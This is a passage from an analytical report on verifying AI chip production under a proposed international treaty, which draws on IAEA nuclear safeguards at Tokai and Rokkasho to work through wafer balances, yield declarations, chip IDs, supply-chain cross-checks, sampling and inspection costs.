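
| False items among 200 | Checks for a 95 percent chance | Checks for a 90 percent chance | Checks for a 20 percent chance |
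|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 180 | 40 |
| 5 | 90 | 74 | 9 |
| 20 | 28 | 22 | 2 |

Inspectors do not know how many items are false, so they work out how many a state would have to falsify to get enough for a bomb. An assembly with 500 kg of uranium enriched to 4 percent contains 20 kg of uranium-235. The significant quantity is 75 kg, so a state would need four assemblies, and inspectors would have to check about 105 of the 200. If the state took only half the uranium from each, it would need eight assemblies. Inspectors would then have to check only 63, but they would need an instrument that can tell a half-empty assembly from a full one.

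Sampling saves inspectors very little work with plutonium fuel. A single fresh MOX assembly with 40 kg of plutonium contains five significant quantities, so d is 1 and inspectors would have to check 190 of the 200 assemblies. Seals and cameras on the store usually work better.

The formula also assumes that inspectors always recognise a false item when they measure it, and that the operator cannot guess which items they will choose or swap an item afterwards.

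### From monthly to random inspections at Tokai

PFPF, the MOX fuel plant with the 69 kg discrepancy, could make about five tonnes of MOX a year, containing a tonne of plutonium. The plant's operator hoped to replace monthly inspections with random ones, as Nagatani, Asano and colleagues describe in *Integrated Safeguards for the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility (PFPF)*.

Under the old system, inspectors made 11 scheduled visits a year and spent 14 person-days on each. A longer annual inspection took another 25 to 30 person-days. The total of about 180 was a fifth of the roughly 950 that the formula allows for a tonne of plutonium. The inspections were still a burden on the operator, which had to stop production for 25 days a year and whose staff spent more than twice as many days supporting them as the inspectors did carrying them out.

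The monthly checks were fairly light. *Integrated Safeguards (IS) for MOX Fuel Facilities*, by Asano, Takahashi and colleagues, gives a non-detection probability (b) of 0.8 for the monthly measurements and 0.1 for the yearly ones, or a 20 percent chance of detection each month and 90 percent at the end of the year. If false items stayed in place all year, 11 monthly checks, each with a new random sample, would have a 91 percent chance of finding at least one. But an operator who knows the dates might be able to put the material back in time for each visit.

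After its favourable finding about Japan, the IAEA relaxed several of the country's timeliness goals, for example from three months to one year for spent fuel. It applied the new rules to ordinary reactors in September 2004 and to low-enriched uranium fuel plants in January 2005. It kept the one-month goal for MOX plants. An IAEA advisory group suggested more remote monitoring and less predictable inspections instead.

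PFPF's operator had proposed something similar in March 2004. The IAEA then widened the idea to the whole Tokai site and agreed the concept with Japan in March 2007. The operator would declare its material more often, for example once a week, so that inspectors could also close a balance every week. Instruments throughout the plant would send their data to the inspectors' office. Two inspectors would come for one day at 30 minutes' notice, fewer than ten times a year.

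The 30 minutes matter because material at PFPF starts to move at 9 a.m. Inspectors would announce themselves at 8:30. The plant's computerised accounts can produce a list of every item in 15 to 20 minutes, and the operator would say which items were due to go into a glove box that day. By nine, inspectors would have chosen what to check, starting with the items about to move. If they chose an item already in a glove box, they would set up portable cameras around the box and measure the item when it came out. Production would continue, apart from short delays to the chosen items.

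The visits would take about 20 person-days a year instead of 154, and the plant would gain 22 days of production. These are forecasts, because the operator had not yet rehearsed the procedure when Nagatani and colleagues wrote.

The plan has some weak points. Inspecting on ten random days out of 250 gives only a 59 percent chance of a visit in any particular month, so the one-month goal depends largely on the weekly balances and the remote instruments. The operator would also compile its list after hearing that inspectors were coming, which is weaker than a true mailbox. The list would still have to agree with the earlier weekly declarations, though. The surprise visits would also leave out waste and the powder stuck in the glove boxes, which inspectors would check at the yearly inventory and between production campaigns. That seems a serious gap given this plant's history.

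### Costs and staff

The IAEA, the Japanese government and JNFL shared the funding of the safeguards project at Rokkasho, though Ehinger and Johnson give no total cost. In its final stage the project team had about 35 members, including experts whom the United States, France, Germany, Britain and Japan provided free of charge. Other governments' support programmes developed and supplied much of the equipment. Five people led the project between 1991 and 2006, which made it harder to keep experience in the team. Ehinger and Johnson think the operator, the state and the IAEA have to share the burden, and the operator has to carry the largest part.

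According to the Nuclear Material Control Center, Japan's continuing support for the IAEA includes cost-free experts in chemistry and MOX fuel, training for inspectors at Rokkasho since 2023, and help with the J-MOX systems since 2008.

The center's inspections and analysis cost roughly 1.9 million yen per person-day of inspection, based on its fiscal 2026 budget of 3.48 billion yen for both and the 1,798 person-days its inspectors worked in 2024. The inspections alone cost less, because the budget also pays for laboratory work.

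The inspectors' pay would be a small part of the cost of running Rokkasho at the legal ceiling. If each inspector spent 150 days a year inside the plant, the IAEA would need about 18 of them. At the $100,000 a year after tax that the IAEA offered its laboratory analysts, their basic pay would total $1.8 million a year. JNFL would need more people than the IAEA. If its staff spent two days on support for each day an inspector spent in the plant, as at PFPF, the work would take about 5,400 person-days a year, or roughly 25 full-time jobs.

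## Counting the output of a chip plant

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because they are separate items. A fab (a plant that makes chips on silicon wafers) can count its wafers exactly, though its records could still be false.

### From wafer to AI chip

An AI chip starts as a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. Over about three months, machines in the fab build circuits on it layer by layer, until it carries a grid of identical rectangles called dies. A tester checks each die, and a saw cuts the wafer apart. The share of dies that pass the test is the yield.

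A logic die, which does the computing, needs memory close by. Most AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. A packaging plant mounts the logic dies and the memory stacks on a densely wired base. Nvidia's H100 has one logic die and five memory stacks, and its H200 has one die and six stacks, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). The newer Blackwell chips have two large dies and eight stacks, according to the research group Epoch AI.

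Few companies can do this work. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic dies and dominates CoWoS, the packaging method that AI chips need. According to the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, most AI chips use versions of a single TSMC process, which probably runs at only two or three plants. China has its own supply chain, in which Huawei designs chips, SMIC makes the logic dies and CXMT makes memory.

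| Step | Main firms in 2026 | What inspectors could count |
|---|---|---|
| Making wafers | TSMC; SMIC in China | Wafers started, scrapped and finished |
| Testing and cutting wafers | The fab or a contractor | Good and rejected dies |
| Making memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron; CXMT in China | Memory stacks made, rejected and shipped |
| Packaging | TSMC | Dies and stacks received, finished chips, failed packages |
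| Final testing and assembly into servers | Contractors of the chip designers | Finished chips, by their IDs |

### A balance in whole numbers

The accounts of a fab need two equations:

wafers started = wafers finished + wafers scrapped + wafers in process

dies on finished wafers = good dies + rejected dies

If the fab was already running when the count began, the wafers inside it at that moment go on the left side of the first equation as an opening inventory.

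Wafers and dies are discrete items, so counting them involves no measurement error, unlike calculating a plutonium plant's material unaccounted for (MUF). If the count is one wafer short, either somebody made a mistake in the records or the wafer is gone.

Suppose a fab starts 10,000 wafers a month, each with room for 60 large dies, and takes three months to process each wafer. (The figures in this example are illustrative.) If it scraps none, it produces 600,000 candidate dies a month and has about 30,000 wafers in process at any time. Wafers usually travel in sealed carriers that hold 25, so taking inventory would mean finding about 1,200 carriers and checking that each is full.

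A half-finished wafer is of little use to a state unless it has another fab that can finish it, so wafers in their last weeks of production are the most tempting to take. An operator could also falsely record finished wafers as scrap. Doing this with 1 percent of wafers would hide 100 wafers a month, containing 6,000 candidate dies. A fairly simple remedy is for the operator to keep scrapped wafers for inspectors to count.

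The balance also needs the right boundary. At SMIC, an automated overhead track carries wafers between two fabs, according to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. The United States has put one building on its trade blacklist but treats the other as a separate fab, although the two work as one. If inspectors drew up a balance for only one building, they would have to count every wafer the track carried in or out.

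### Good dies declared as rejects

The second equation is harder to verify, because somebody has to decide which dies are good. If the true yield in the example is 70 percent, the fab makes 420,000 good dies a month and 180,000 rejects. If the operator declares a yield of 69 percent, it reports 414,000 good dies and 186,000 rejects. It can then keep 6,000 good dies a month, or 72,000 a year, and the accounts still balance exactly.

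An outsider could not tell that the declared yield was false. Epoch AI puts typical yields for advanced dies at 50 to 85 percent, and yields change as engineers improve a process.

Inspectors could compare the claim with yields for other products from the same line. Epoch AI notes that if defects are spread evenly, yield falls exponentially as dies get larger. In the simplest model,

yield = e^(−D × A)

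where D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. A yield of 70 percent on an 8 cm² die implies 0.045 defects per square centimetre. A 1 cm² phone chip from the same line should then have a yield of 95.6 percent. If the operator claims 60 percent for the large die, the model predicts 93.8 percent for the phone chip, and inspectors would probably notice the mismatch. If it claims 69 percent, the prediction is 95.5 percent. The model is too crude for anyone to rely on a difference of a tenth of a point.

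### How many hidden chips would matter

The closest counterpart to plutonium's significant quantity is the threshold in a proposed treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require monitoring for any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. A cluster at that threshold cost about $500,000 in 2025.

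The choice of 16 H100s is based partly on how long training would take. The proposed agreement would require approval for training runs above 10²² operations and ban those above 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would reach the first threshold in about a week and the second in two years.

If each of the 6,000 dies hidden in a month became an H100, the chips would fill 375 clusters of 16. Working together at the same efficiency, they would reach the banned level in about two days.

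Other proposals set much higher limits. Koopmanschap and Barten list those in Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, both from 2025, which restrict operations per second. An H100 performs at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 8-bit format common in AI, so these limits convert roughly as follows:

| Limit | Number of H100s | Time to collect them at 6,000 a month | Overstatement of rejects that would hide them in a year |
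|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, Scher and colleagues | 16 | 2 hours | 0.0002 percentage points |
| Licence, *A Narrow Path* (10¹⁷) | 50 | 6 hours | 0.0007 |
| Licence, *Keep the Future Human* (10¹⁸) | 500 | 2.5 days | 0.007 |
| Ban, *A Narrow Path* (10¹⁹) | 5,000 | 25 days | 0.07 |
| Ban, *Keep the Future Human* (10²⁰) | 50,000 | 8 months | 0.7 |

Inspectors could tolerate an error of half a percentage point in the yield if a cluster needed 50,000 chips to be dangerous, but no yield claim would be reliable enough to rule out 16 hidden chips. Monitoring begins at 16 chips, though Scher and colleagues think the training a cluster that small can do probably poses minimal risk. A better counterpart to the significant quantity might be the number of chips that could complete a banned training run in a month. On their assumptions, that is about 390 H100s, which an operator could hide in a year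 by overstating the reject rate by 0.005 percentage points.

### Following every reject to destruction

The draft agreement contains a rule that would help. Under its Article V, broken or defective AI chips count as working chips until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction, and nobody may salvage parts without permission. The rule concerns AI chips, but the treaty could extend it to rejected dies. The second equation would then become

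dies on finished wafers = good dies + rejects destroyed under supervision + rejects in store

Understating its yield would no longer be enough for the operator to hide good dies, because it would have to present every declared reject for destruction. To keep 6,000 good dies that it had declared as rejects, it would need 6,000 other objects to destroy in their place.

Inspectors could look for such substitutes by sampling, using the same formula as for fuel assemblies. If there are 6,000 fakes among 186,000 rejects, checking about 90 rejects gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one fake. With 390 fakes, they would have to check about 1,400 dies, and with only 16 fakes, about 31,000. This assumes that they can recognise any fake they check.

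Counting could be easier if the rejected dies stayed on the sticky film that holds the dies in place after a wafer is sawn. A machine picks the good dies off this film, so if a wafer had 60 dies and the film has 42 gaps, 42 dies have gone to packaging or somewhere else.

Some rejects also still work, at least partly. A die with a few faulty sections may run as a slower chip if the manufacturer switches those sections off. If a tenth of the 180,000 monthly rejects could run at half speed, a state that recovered them would gain the equivalent of 9,000 good dies a month, more than from the false yield claim. The accounts therefore need a category for partly working dies, and "reject" should mean a die that will be destroyed.

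### AI wafers declared as something else

An operator could also misdeclare whole wafers. The fabs that make AI chips mostly make other products, such as phone processors. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used only about 12 percent of the world's advanced logic dies in 2025.

Suppose the 10,000 AI wafers in the example come from a fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month. If the operator secretly makes AI chips on 1 percent of the other 90,000, it gains 900 AI wafers. At 60 dies per wafer and a yield of 70 percent, that makes 37,800 good dies a month, six times as many as it gains from the false yield claim. Inspectors therefore also have to check what is on the wafers declared as ordinary, or at least on a random sample of them.

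The book's website says that AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips by their large memory and their special circuits for multiplying matrices. Scher and colleagues are less confident and warn that it is hard to judge what a chip does from its outward appearance. Checking for large memory works only after packaging, because a die on a wafer has no memory stacks yet. Finished chips are therefore the easiest to identify, but a state could divert the dies before packaging.

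### Chip IDs and a committed record

Many processors carry an electronic chip ID, which the manufacturer burns into each die during wafer testing by blowing fuses. The ID typically contains the production lot, the wafer number and the die's position on the wafer. An inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the chip's package. An attacker could spoil the ID by blowing more fuses. But blown fuses can't be restored electrically, so to change the ID to a chosen value, the attacker would have to open the package and rebuild the circuit with an ion beam.

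These IDs would connect a finished chip to the wafer balance. If a wafer has 60 positions, the record should have 60 entries, each listing a finished chip, a die in storage or a destroyed reject. If a lot has 25 wafers and the record covers only 24, inspectors know which wafer to ask about. A completely dead die may have no readable ID, so the record has to identify it by its position on the wafer.

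TSMC very probably keeps an archive of its chips' IDs, but a dishonest employee could alter it to cover up smuggling. In August 2025 the Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, on suspicion of stealing process secrets. Naci Cankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, suggests that TSMC publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the archive, so that any later change would be obvious.

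The fingerprint comes from a structure called a Merkle tree. A mathematical function turns each chip's entry into a short code, and even a tiny change to the entry produces a completely different code. The function then combines the codes in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one code is left. TSMC would publish only this last code, and a new one whenever it added a batch of chips. Competitors would not learn the IDs or the number of chips. To prove to an inspector that a chip was in a record of a million, TSMC would have to reveal only that chip's entry and 20 of the intermediate codes.

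The fingerprint shows that nobody has changed the record since TSMC published it, but not that the record was originally complete or true. Cankaya acknowledges that it might not have been but considers this far-fetched, because someone would have had to make secret chips before governments had much reason to want them, without outsiders or whistleblowers noticing.

That is a good answer for chips from past years, and a reason to publish the fingerprint soon. It is much weaker for chips made once a treaty looks possible, because a state would then have an obvious reason to keep some wafers out of the record. From then on, inspectors would need their own wafer count to compare with the record.

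A complete record would also not show who has the chips. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million AI dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. TSMC's archive presumably lists those dies, but they still reached Huawei.

If inspectors find a chip whose ID is not in the record, they have strong evidence of secret production. If 1 percent of the chips in a data centre are unrecorded, checking 300 at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But a state would be more likely to put such chips in a data centre that inspectors did not know about.

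### Cross-checks along the supply chain

A state that hides logic dies still needs memory and packaging to turn them into working chips. To make 6,000 H100s a month, it would need 30,000 memory stacks and enough capacity to package 6,000 chips. If inspectors also count stacks at the memory makers, the operator has to falsify two sets of records, which may belong to companies in different countries.

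AI chips are also easier to spot at the memory and packaging stages than at the fab. According to Epoch AI, the four American designers that use about 12 percent of advanced logic dies took over 90 percent of both HBM and CoWoS packaging in 2025. A fab can hide undeclared AI wafers among phone wafers, but few products other than AI chips need large amounts of HBM.

Epoch AI uses such ratios to work out how many components an AI chip company consumes:

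logic wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

If each chip has one logic die, 100,000 chips would need about 2,450 wafers, assuming 60 dies per wafer, a die yield of 70 percent and a packaging yield of 97 percent. If a company had received 2,700 wafers, inspectors would want to know what happened to the other 250.

The components also have to be from the right period. Epoch AI assumes that a logic wafer leaves the fab about ten weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging begins about eight weeks before shipment. If production is growing by 5 percent a month, the fab will finish about 12 percent more dies this month than ship in finished chips, even though nothing is missing. Chip IDs would solve this by letting inspectors follow individual lots.

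An operator could hide missing chips by falsely reporting that their packaging had failed. When packaging fails, the manufacturer has to discard both the logic die and the memory attached to it, so a false report would account for both and the two counts would still agree. Epoch AI puts packaging yields for the more mature version of CoWoS at 95 to 99 percent. In the example, each percentage point equals 4,200 chips a month. Failed packages would therefore need supervised destruction, just as rejected dies do.

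The problem is larger where yields are poor. According to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, industry sources told the think tank CSIS that about 75 percent of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips survived packaging. The article also puts SMIC's yield of fully functional dies at 20 percent. When 80 percent of dies are not fully functional, a false claim that another 1 percent failed would be very hard to spot.

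Counting HBM also works only for chips that use it. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's Ascend 950PR probably has a cheaper kind of memory. Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of these chips in 2026, half of its estimated output for the year.

Inspectors could also check the count against the tester's logs, which record a result for every die. The number of passes should match the number of dies that go to packaging or storage. Each finished chip goes through another test, which gives a second count. The logs belong to the operator, so inspectors would have to protect them against tampering, as they do with shared instruments at Rokkasho. The logs would be most useful if the tester sent each result to the inspectors immediately, before the operator knew which dies it would want to hide.

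### Proposals to track chips from the fab

The basic scheme for tracking AI chips from the factory dates to at least 2023. Monitors count chips at the fab and record each transfer of wafers, dies and finished chips. If any disappear, the last recorded holder is responsible. When a chip reaches its owner, its ID goes into a shared directory, and inspectors check the directory by asking to see randomly chosen chips.

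Article VI of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues puts this into treaty language. Monitoring would start with the fabrication of logic dies and memory and continue through testing, packaging and assembly until the chips were in a declared data centre. A plant that the treaty's technical body could not track would have to stop making AI chips. Member states could normally sell chips to one another, but the treaty's executive council would have to agree unanimously to any sale of chip-making equipment. The council could also cap annual production to prevent any member from stockpiling chips and then leaving the treaty.

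The article leaves the monitoring methods and the definition of an AI chip to an annex that does not exist yet. Those details would determine whether the operator could misdeclare rejects or ordinary wafers.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also calls for custody records, production limits and a global chip registry. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, six of which include production tracking but only three of which include fab inspections.

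Koopmanschap and Barten think production tracking is feasible because so few companies can make the parts. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of known sites. They also think nobody could build a secret fab for leading AI chips today, though this could change if far fewer chips, or simpler ones, were enough to pose a danger.

The paper leaves the details to future work and does not analyse how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Because there are few companies, inspectors would know which plants to visit, but an operator working with its government could still lie about its yield. The paper's conclusion seems right for smuggling and secret fabs, but less certain for false declarations at a known fab.

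The book's website mentions a simpler fallback, which is to ban AI chip production altogether. Inspectors would then not have to worry about yields, but they would still have to check that the fabs weren't making AI chips.

### How well outsiders can estimate production now

Without access to the plants, outsiders must infer production from sales, prices and leaks. This works fairly well for companies that publish detailed accounts. Epoch AI estimates TSMC's output of 3-nanometre wafers by dividing the revenue from that process by an assumed price of $20,000 per wafer. For the last quarter of 2025, revenue of $8 billion gives an estimate of 400,000 wafers. Epoch AI's estimates for the four quarters of that year are 4 to 13 percent higher than SemiAnalysis's.

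Estimates for Huawei are much further apart:

| Source | Huawei's AI chips in 2025 |
|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 or fewer |
| SemiAnalysis, as McGuire reports it | 200,000–300,000, though with enough capacity for up to 1.5 million dies |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, also in McGuire | 300,000–400,000 |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 |

The first figure comes from a US official's testimony to Congress, quoted in Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. This fits the middle of the table.

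For 2025, McGuire deliberately assumed a high figure of 800,000, twice the highest public estimate he had found. Epoch AI later estimated the same number.

Some of the disagreement is probably about what to count. The Ascend 910C contains two logic dies, so a figure for dies can be twice the figure for chips. Huawei also used dies from TSMC and stockpiled foreign memory, which an estimate of China's own production capacity might leave out. The Decoder reports that SemiAnalysis estimated the memory stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. SemiAnalysis expected two million memory stacks from CXMT in the following year, which it estimated would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 chips.

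Data on fabs are not enough to determine how many chips they make. The usual measure, wafer starts per month, is the maximum number of wafers a fab can process and doesn't account for yield or die size. OECD's *The chip landscape* describes the commercial figures as educated guesses that probably understate China's capacity. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. If SMIC devoted all of it to Huawei's AI chips, it could make tens of millions of dies a year, so an estimate of Huawei's AI chip output depends heavily on how much of that capacity Huawei gets.

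Optimists think intelligence agencies can estimate a rival's total stock of chips to within 5 percent, partly because companies have had little reason so far to falsify their records. The gap between estimates for Huawei casts doubt on this. Even a 5 percent error could matter a lot under a treaty that required deep cuts. Suppose a state has a million chips and agrees to destroy 90 percent of them, but the other side knows of only 950,000. The state destroys 90 percent of the known chips, or 855,000, and keeps 145,000, which is 45 percent more than the 100,000 that the treaty intended.

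### Chips that already exist

A production count that begins tomorrow will not include the chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten consider these the harder problem. They report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that researchers could trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. (ChinaTalk gives nearly the same total as computing power equal to 20 million H100s, so the unit is probably H100-equivalents and not individual chips.)

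Knowing who owns the chips does not reveal where they are. The facilities Epoch AI has identified house only 15 percent of the total, although it looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think that satellites and other methods can find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a shipping container and looks like any other air-conditioned building.

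ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the computing power available to China in H100-equivalents:

| Source of the computing power | Median estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad that Chinese users can rent | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
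| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Chips in the fourth row are outside China, so a treaty would count them in the countries where they are. The median for chips in China is about 1.8 million. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing power China's AI models need, also came to roughly 2.8 million.

A single new case can change such estimates considerably. News of a plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China raised the median smuggling estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

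The fab in the example would need almost 14 years to hide a million dies by overstating its reject rate by one percentage point. This supports Koopmanschap and Barten's view that existing chips are the bigger gap at the start of a treaty. But AI chips typically stay useful for only a few years, so a hidden stock loses value over time, while a fab that overstates its rejects can keep hiding new chips.

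Chip production is also growing fast. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. The whole existing stock equals about 20 million H100s, so each year without a count at the fabs could add more untracked computing power than all previous years combined.

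## Instruments, sample tests and inspectors at a chip plant

A fab's operator keeps the records that a chip count depends on, so inspectors would need their own evidence. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* gives two examples of what they might check: that a plant makes no more than a set number of chips, or that it makes only authorised designs.

Most of the methods at Rokkasho have some equivalent at a chip plant. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a fairly complete set of equivalents, as an illustration rather than a policy recommendation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also cover chip plants, but they mostly give each measure a few lines, so much of the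 detail has to come from analogy with nuclear plants.

| At a nuclear plant | At a chip plant | Origin of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Tank gauges and neutron detectors | Counters on the chip-making machines or their power supply | Baker |
| Cameras and seals on stores | Cameras that count the dies on each finished wafer | Inference from Rokkasho |
| Detectors at the exits | Checks on what enters and leaves the site | Baker |
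| On-site laboratory | A room at the plant for testing random chips | Sampling from Wasil and colleagues; the room is an inference |
| Comparing pipes with drawings | Searches for secret rooms and undeclared machines | Baker |
| Mailbox declarations | Wafer records that the operator cannot change later | Inference from fuel plants |
| Resident inspectors | Continuous monitoring of the fab | Wasil and colleagues; Scher and Thiergart |

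### Cameras and counters

Unlike plutonium, chips emit no radiation, so inspectors can't use a passive detector to tell an AI chip from a phone chip. They have to identify an AI chip by its markings, electronic ID or size, or by an electrical test. Scher and Thiergart expect lost or stolen AI chips to be hard to find, partly because they look like other computer hardware from a distance.

Die size is probably the easiest of these for an unattended instrument to check. A wafer holds about 60 dies of 8 cm², the size in the earlier example, but about 640 phone chips of 1 cm². A camera at the wafer store could count the dies on every finished wafer and compare the number with the operator's declaration. It would not need to see any circuits, because a resolution of a tenth of a millimetre is enough to show the grid of dies. The smallest parts of the circuits are thousands of times finer.

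Some server and gaming processors are also large, so inspectors could use the camera only to choose which wafers to examine more closely. An operator could also split an AI processor into several small dies and join them during packaging. Inspectors would then have to rely on their counts at the packaging plant.

Wasil's group suggests estimating a fab's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines, which project the circuit patterns onto the wafers. Suppose each machine can expose 150 wafers an hour and each wafer needs 20 exposures. Running without a break, one machine could complete 5,400 wafers in a 30-day month, and 20 machines could complete 108,000. If the operator declares 100,000, the fab could have made another 8,000 without declaring them. Hidden machines would raise the true maximum above this estimate.

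Baker's counters would give a more precise figure. In this example, 100,000 wafers should need two million exposures, and 900 undeclared wafers would add 18,000. Fabs sometimes strip a faulty pattern off a wafer and expose it again, so an operator could hide this increase of less than 1 percent by exaggerating the number of repeats. The counter should therefore record the wafer's ID at each exposure. It would still not detect AI wafers declared as phone wafers, so the plant would also need the camera.

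Another camera on the test floor could watch the machine that picks good dies off the sawn wafer, which would give inspectors a count independent of the tester's logs.

The exit is harder to monitor. American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of each other's missile plants, and Baker notes that these perimeter monitors were not allowed inside. Chip makers would like that arrangement because it exposes none of their methods. But a missile needs a large vehicle, whereas a bare 8 cm² die weighs about 1.4 grams. The 6,000 dies a month that the operator in the earlier example could hide would weigh less than 9 kg and fit in a suitcase. Inspectors would have to search bags, deliveries and waste, and could still easily miss a few hundred dies.

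All this would produce a lot of footage. Scher and Thiergart suggest that AI systems that all parties trust could review video from data centres, and the same systems could review video from fabs.

### Testing a random sample

Suppose a plant has packed 10,000 processors that it declares as an ordinary model, but 100 of them are really AI chips. Inspectors need to test about 295 processors to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one AI chip, by the same formula as for fuel assemblies. The number is the same if the plant declares the whole lot as AI chips and the operator has replaced 100 of them with cheap substitutes. Baker uses a different formula, which allows for picking the same chip twice and gives 298.

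The sample size depends heavily on how many false chips matter, and on how reliably the test recognises one:

| False chips among 10,000 | Tests needed if the test always works | Tests needed if it recognises 80 percent of false chips |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,710 | 2,130 |
| 100 | 295 | 370 |
| 390 | 77 | 96 |

The first row corresponds to the draft treaty's monitoring threshold, and the last row to the number of H100s that could complete a banned training run in a month.

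Inspectors would first read each chip's markings and ID and look the chip up in the fab's record. Scher and Thiergart warn that a basic serial number would not stop a determined state. They prefer an ID that the chip protects with a secret key, or one based on tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can copy. Many AI chips already have some version of such an ID, but it is unclear how well it would withstand an attack by a government.

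The next step is a performance test, in which the chip runs a large calculation with a known answer and inspectors compare its speed with that of a reference chip. If a chip declared as an H100 takes twice as long as the reference, something is wrong. A slow result is weaker evidence that a chip is the ordinary processor the operator declared, because software may be slowing down a faster chip. Inspectors could guard against a rigged tester by including a few reference chips that the operator cannot recognise, as laboratories do with samples of known plutonium content.

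The cost of the tests is largely guesswork. In an estimate for data centres, Baker assumed that examining one chip would take 100 chips out of use for a day, so examining a sample of 295 would use up 29,500 chip-days. If an H100 costs roughly $31,000, as the figures from Scher and colleagues imply, and lasts four years, each chip-day is worth about $21 and the interruption would cost about $630,000.

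Testing at the plant should be much cheaper because the chips are not yet in use. Holding back 295 chips for a day would cost about $6,000 in lost working life, and holding back the whole lot would cost about $210,000. Staff and equipment would add to these costs. If each test took an hour, including handling, ten test stations could finish the sample in 30 hours. Chips that passed could rejoin the shipment.

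Inspectors would also want to open a few chips and compare the circuits with the declared design. This destroys the chip and takes much longer. An 8 cm² die divides into 8 trillion squares measuring 10 nanometres on a side. A microscope that recorded 100 million of them a second would need 22 hours for one layer and two weeks for 15 layers, not counting the time to strip each layer away. For the finest circuits, a resolution of 10 nanometres may not be sharp enough.

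Inspectors who opened ten chips would have only about a 10 percent chance of picking any of the 100 false ones. Opening chips is more useful for checking a design that all the chips share, but researchers still have to develop a way to check whether a scanned chip layout matches the code that describes the design, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

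Neither a count nor a performance test can show that a chip is free of hidden circuits. Wasil's group suggests taking some samples midway through production, so that inspectors could photograph the lower layers before the fab covers them. Scher and Thiergart would also have inspectors study the chip designs. They suggest giving this work to a small group of experts from each country, under strict rules against leaks.

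A test room at the chip plant would save time, as the laboratory at Rokkasho does, and the design files would not have to leave the site. The operator already has suitable test equipment, but inspectors would have to authenticate it.

### Wafer records and surprise visits

Mailbox declarations should work better at a fab than at a nuclear plant, because wafers are separate items with IDs and the fab's computers already log each wafer's location and completed steps. The operator could post a fingerprint of this log every hour. Unannounced inspectors would then check the full log against the posted fingerprints.

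Inspectors should check the log in both directions. If they pick entries from the log and look for the wafers, they can find missing wafers. To find undeclared wafers, they have to pick wafers from the plant and look them up in the log.

Slow production also helps inspectors. A wafer spends about three months in the fab, so inspectors who came on ten random days a year would have a 94 percent chance of visiting at least once while a particular undeclared wafer was there. The chance was 19 percent for the false fuel assemblies in the earlier example.

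Suppose an operator secretly makes 100 extra wafers a month. With three months' production in the plant, about 12 carriers of undeclared wafers would be among 1,200 declared ones. Inspectors who checked 50 random carriers would have a 40 percent chance of finding at least one of the 12. After ten such visits, the chance would be over 99 percent. This assumes they can reach every carrier, including any in a room that is not on the plans.

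Finished chips leave much sooner. For data centres and chip storage sites, Baker suggests a minimum period between receiving chips and shipping them, so that the operator cannot always claim to have just shipped the ones inspectors ask for. The same rule could apply at a fab. Holding 10,000 AI chips, worth $310 million, for five days would cost about $1 million in lost working life.

Some tasks would still need resident inspectors, or at least frequent visits. An inspector would have to watch rejected dies being destroyed, because the destruction takes minutes and leaves little to check afterwards. Inspectors would also have to be there when a counter failed, or when the fab installed new lithography machines and the instruments needed adjusting.

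Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 plants fabricate leading AI chips. Keeping one inspector at each of 20 plants around the clock, in three daily shifts, would take 21,900 person-days a year, more than the 14,000 days that IAEA inspectors spent at all the world's nuclear sites in 2023. Ten surprise visits a year to each plant, by two inspectors for two days at a time, would take 800 person-days. Covering memory and packaging plants as well would raise both totals.

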